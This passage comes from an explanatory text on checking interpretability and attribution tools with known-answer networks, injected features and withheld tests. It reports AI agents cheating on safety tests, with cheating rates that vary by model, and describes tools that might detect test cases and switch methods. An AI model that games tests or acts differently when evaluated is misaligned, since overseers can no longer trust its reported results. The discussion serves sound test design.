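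### Networks with known answers

Known-answer checks for mechanistic explanations need networks whose inner workings are already known. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. Since the compiler assigns each intermediate result to a particular place in the network, a researcher can check whether a tool finds it there. But compiled networks differ from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and they keep their variables separate, whereas trained networks often store many features in overlapping directions.

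InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, combines intended circuits with more realistic weights. For each network, the developers chose an algorithm and decided which components should carry out each step. They trained the network so that swapping activations in those components had the same effect as swapping the algorithm's variables, and so that the other components did not affect the output. They used the networks to compare methods for finding circuits. Because they fixed the place of each variable in advance, no flexible alignment map could compute the algorithm itself, as happened in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues. The networks are still far smaller than current language models, and they were trained to separate the algorithm's steps neatly between components, which ordinary training may not do.

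Researchers can also train a secret into an ordinary language model and test whether a tool finds it. The secret-word experiment by Torrielli and colleagues, described earlier, used this method to expose an activation oracle that was always fully confident and usually wrong. The rest of such a model is realistic, but the secret may be unrealistically easy to find, because researchers add it in a short burst of extra training instead of letting it develop gradually with the model's other behaviours. Researchers also know less about such a model than about a compiled network, because they know what they trained it to do but not how it represents what it learned.

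A tester can check an attribution tool on any model by adding a feature whose correct score is known. For example, the tester can add a feature z, independent of the others, to a bank's lending model and make the combined model return the original output plus 2z. If z is 0 at the baseline and 1 in the input, it adds exactly 2 whatever the other features are. Its score must therefore be 2 under both the Shapley value and integrated gradients, and the other scores must stay the same. A tool that doubles every score would give z a score of 4, and one that flips every sign would give it −2. The check doesn't show whether the tool divides credit correctly among the bank's original features, which may interact.

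### Builders who know the tests

How strongly a pass suggests that a tool is correct depends on how the builder arrived at the tool. Suppose a set of relations lets through every correct tool and 5% of wrong ones. If a tool has a 50% chance of being correct before the test, passing raises that chance to about 95%.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the builder's approach is mistaken, so that every version it produces is wrong. The builder tries up to 100 versions and submits the first that passes. If each wrong version independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A pass then leaves the probability that the tool is right at about 50%, where it started. A tester needs to know how many versions the builder tried, because the finished tool doesn't show it.

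A wrong tool can satisfy every relation even if its builder didn't intend to deceive anyone. Training a probe on consistency losses or fitting an alignment map to pass intervention tests searches through a huge number of versions of the tool. A degenerate solution satisfies these objectives as well as a correct one and may be easier to find.

An AI agent that writes an analysis tool can also try many versions quickly, and some agents cheat. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. Across the tracker's 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Models differ so much that a tester needs evidence about the particular model before assuming it won't cheat, though these results do not show how often an agent would exploit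 a set of metamorphic relations.

The usual defence is to withhold some of the tests. A withheld relation helps only if it excludes tools that the published ones let through. If the published tests swap some pairs of features and the withheld ones swap other pairs, a doubled tool passes both sets. It would be better to withhold a test of completeness or a case with a known answer. Withheld tests also become less effective with repeated use, because a builder who learns whether one version passed can use that result to guide the next. After enough rounds, the builder is optimising against the withheld tests too. A tester can slow this down by reporting results rarely and replacing tests after use.

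Tests with known answers stay useful for longer if the tester generates new answers each time. In the lending example, the tester can draw a new coefficient for z before every run, so that memorising the answer 2 doesn't help the builder. The test cases should also resemble ordinary use, because a tool could detect a very simple model and switch to a method that works only for simple models, much as some software behaves differently when it detects an inspection. The tester can also run each input on a fresh copy of the tool, which stops a tool with a memory from fitting its second answer to its first, as in the addition test.

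A builder who knows how the tester generates the cases can still make a wrong tool that passes all of them. For example, a tool could score independent features correctly but divide the credit for interactions at random, using the model's weights as the seed. It would pass the lending check for every coefficient. To catch it, the tester needs known answers for models whose features interact.
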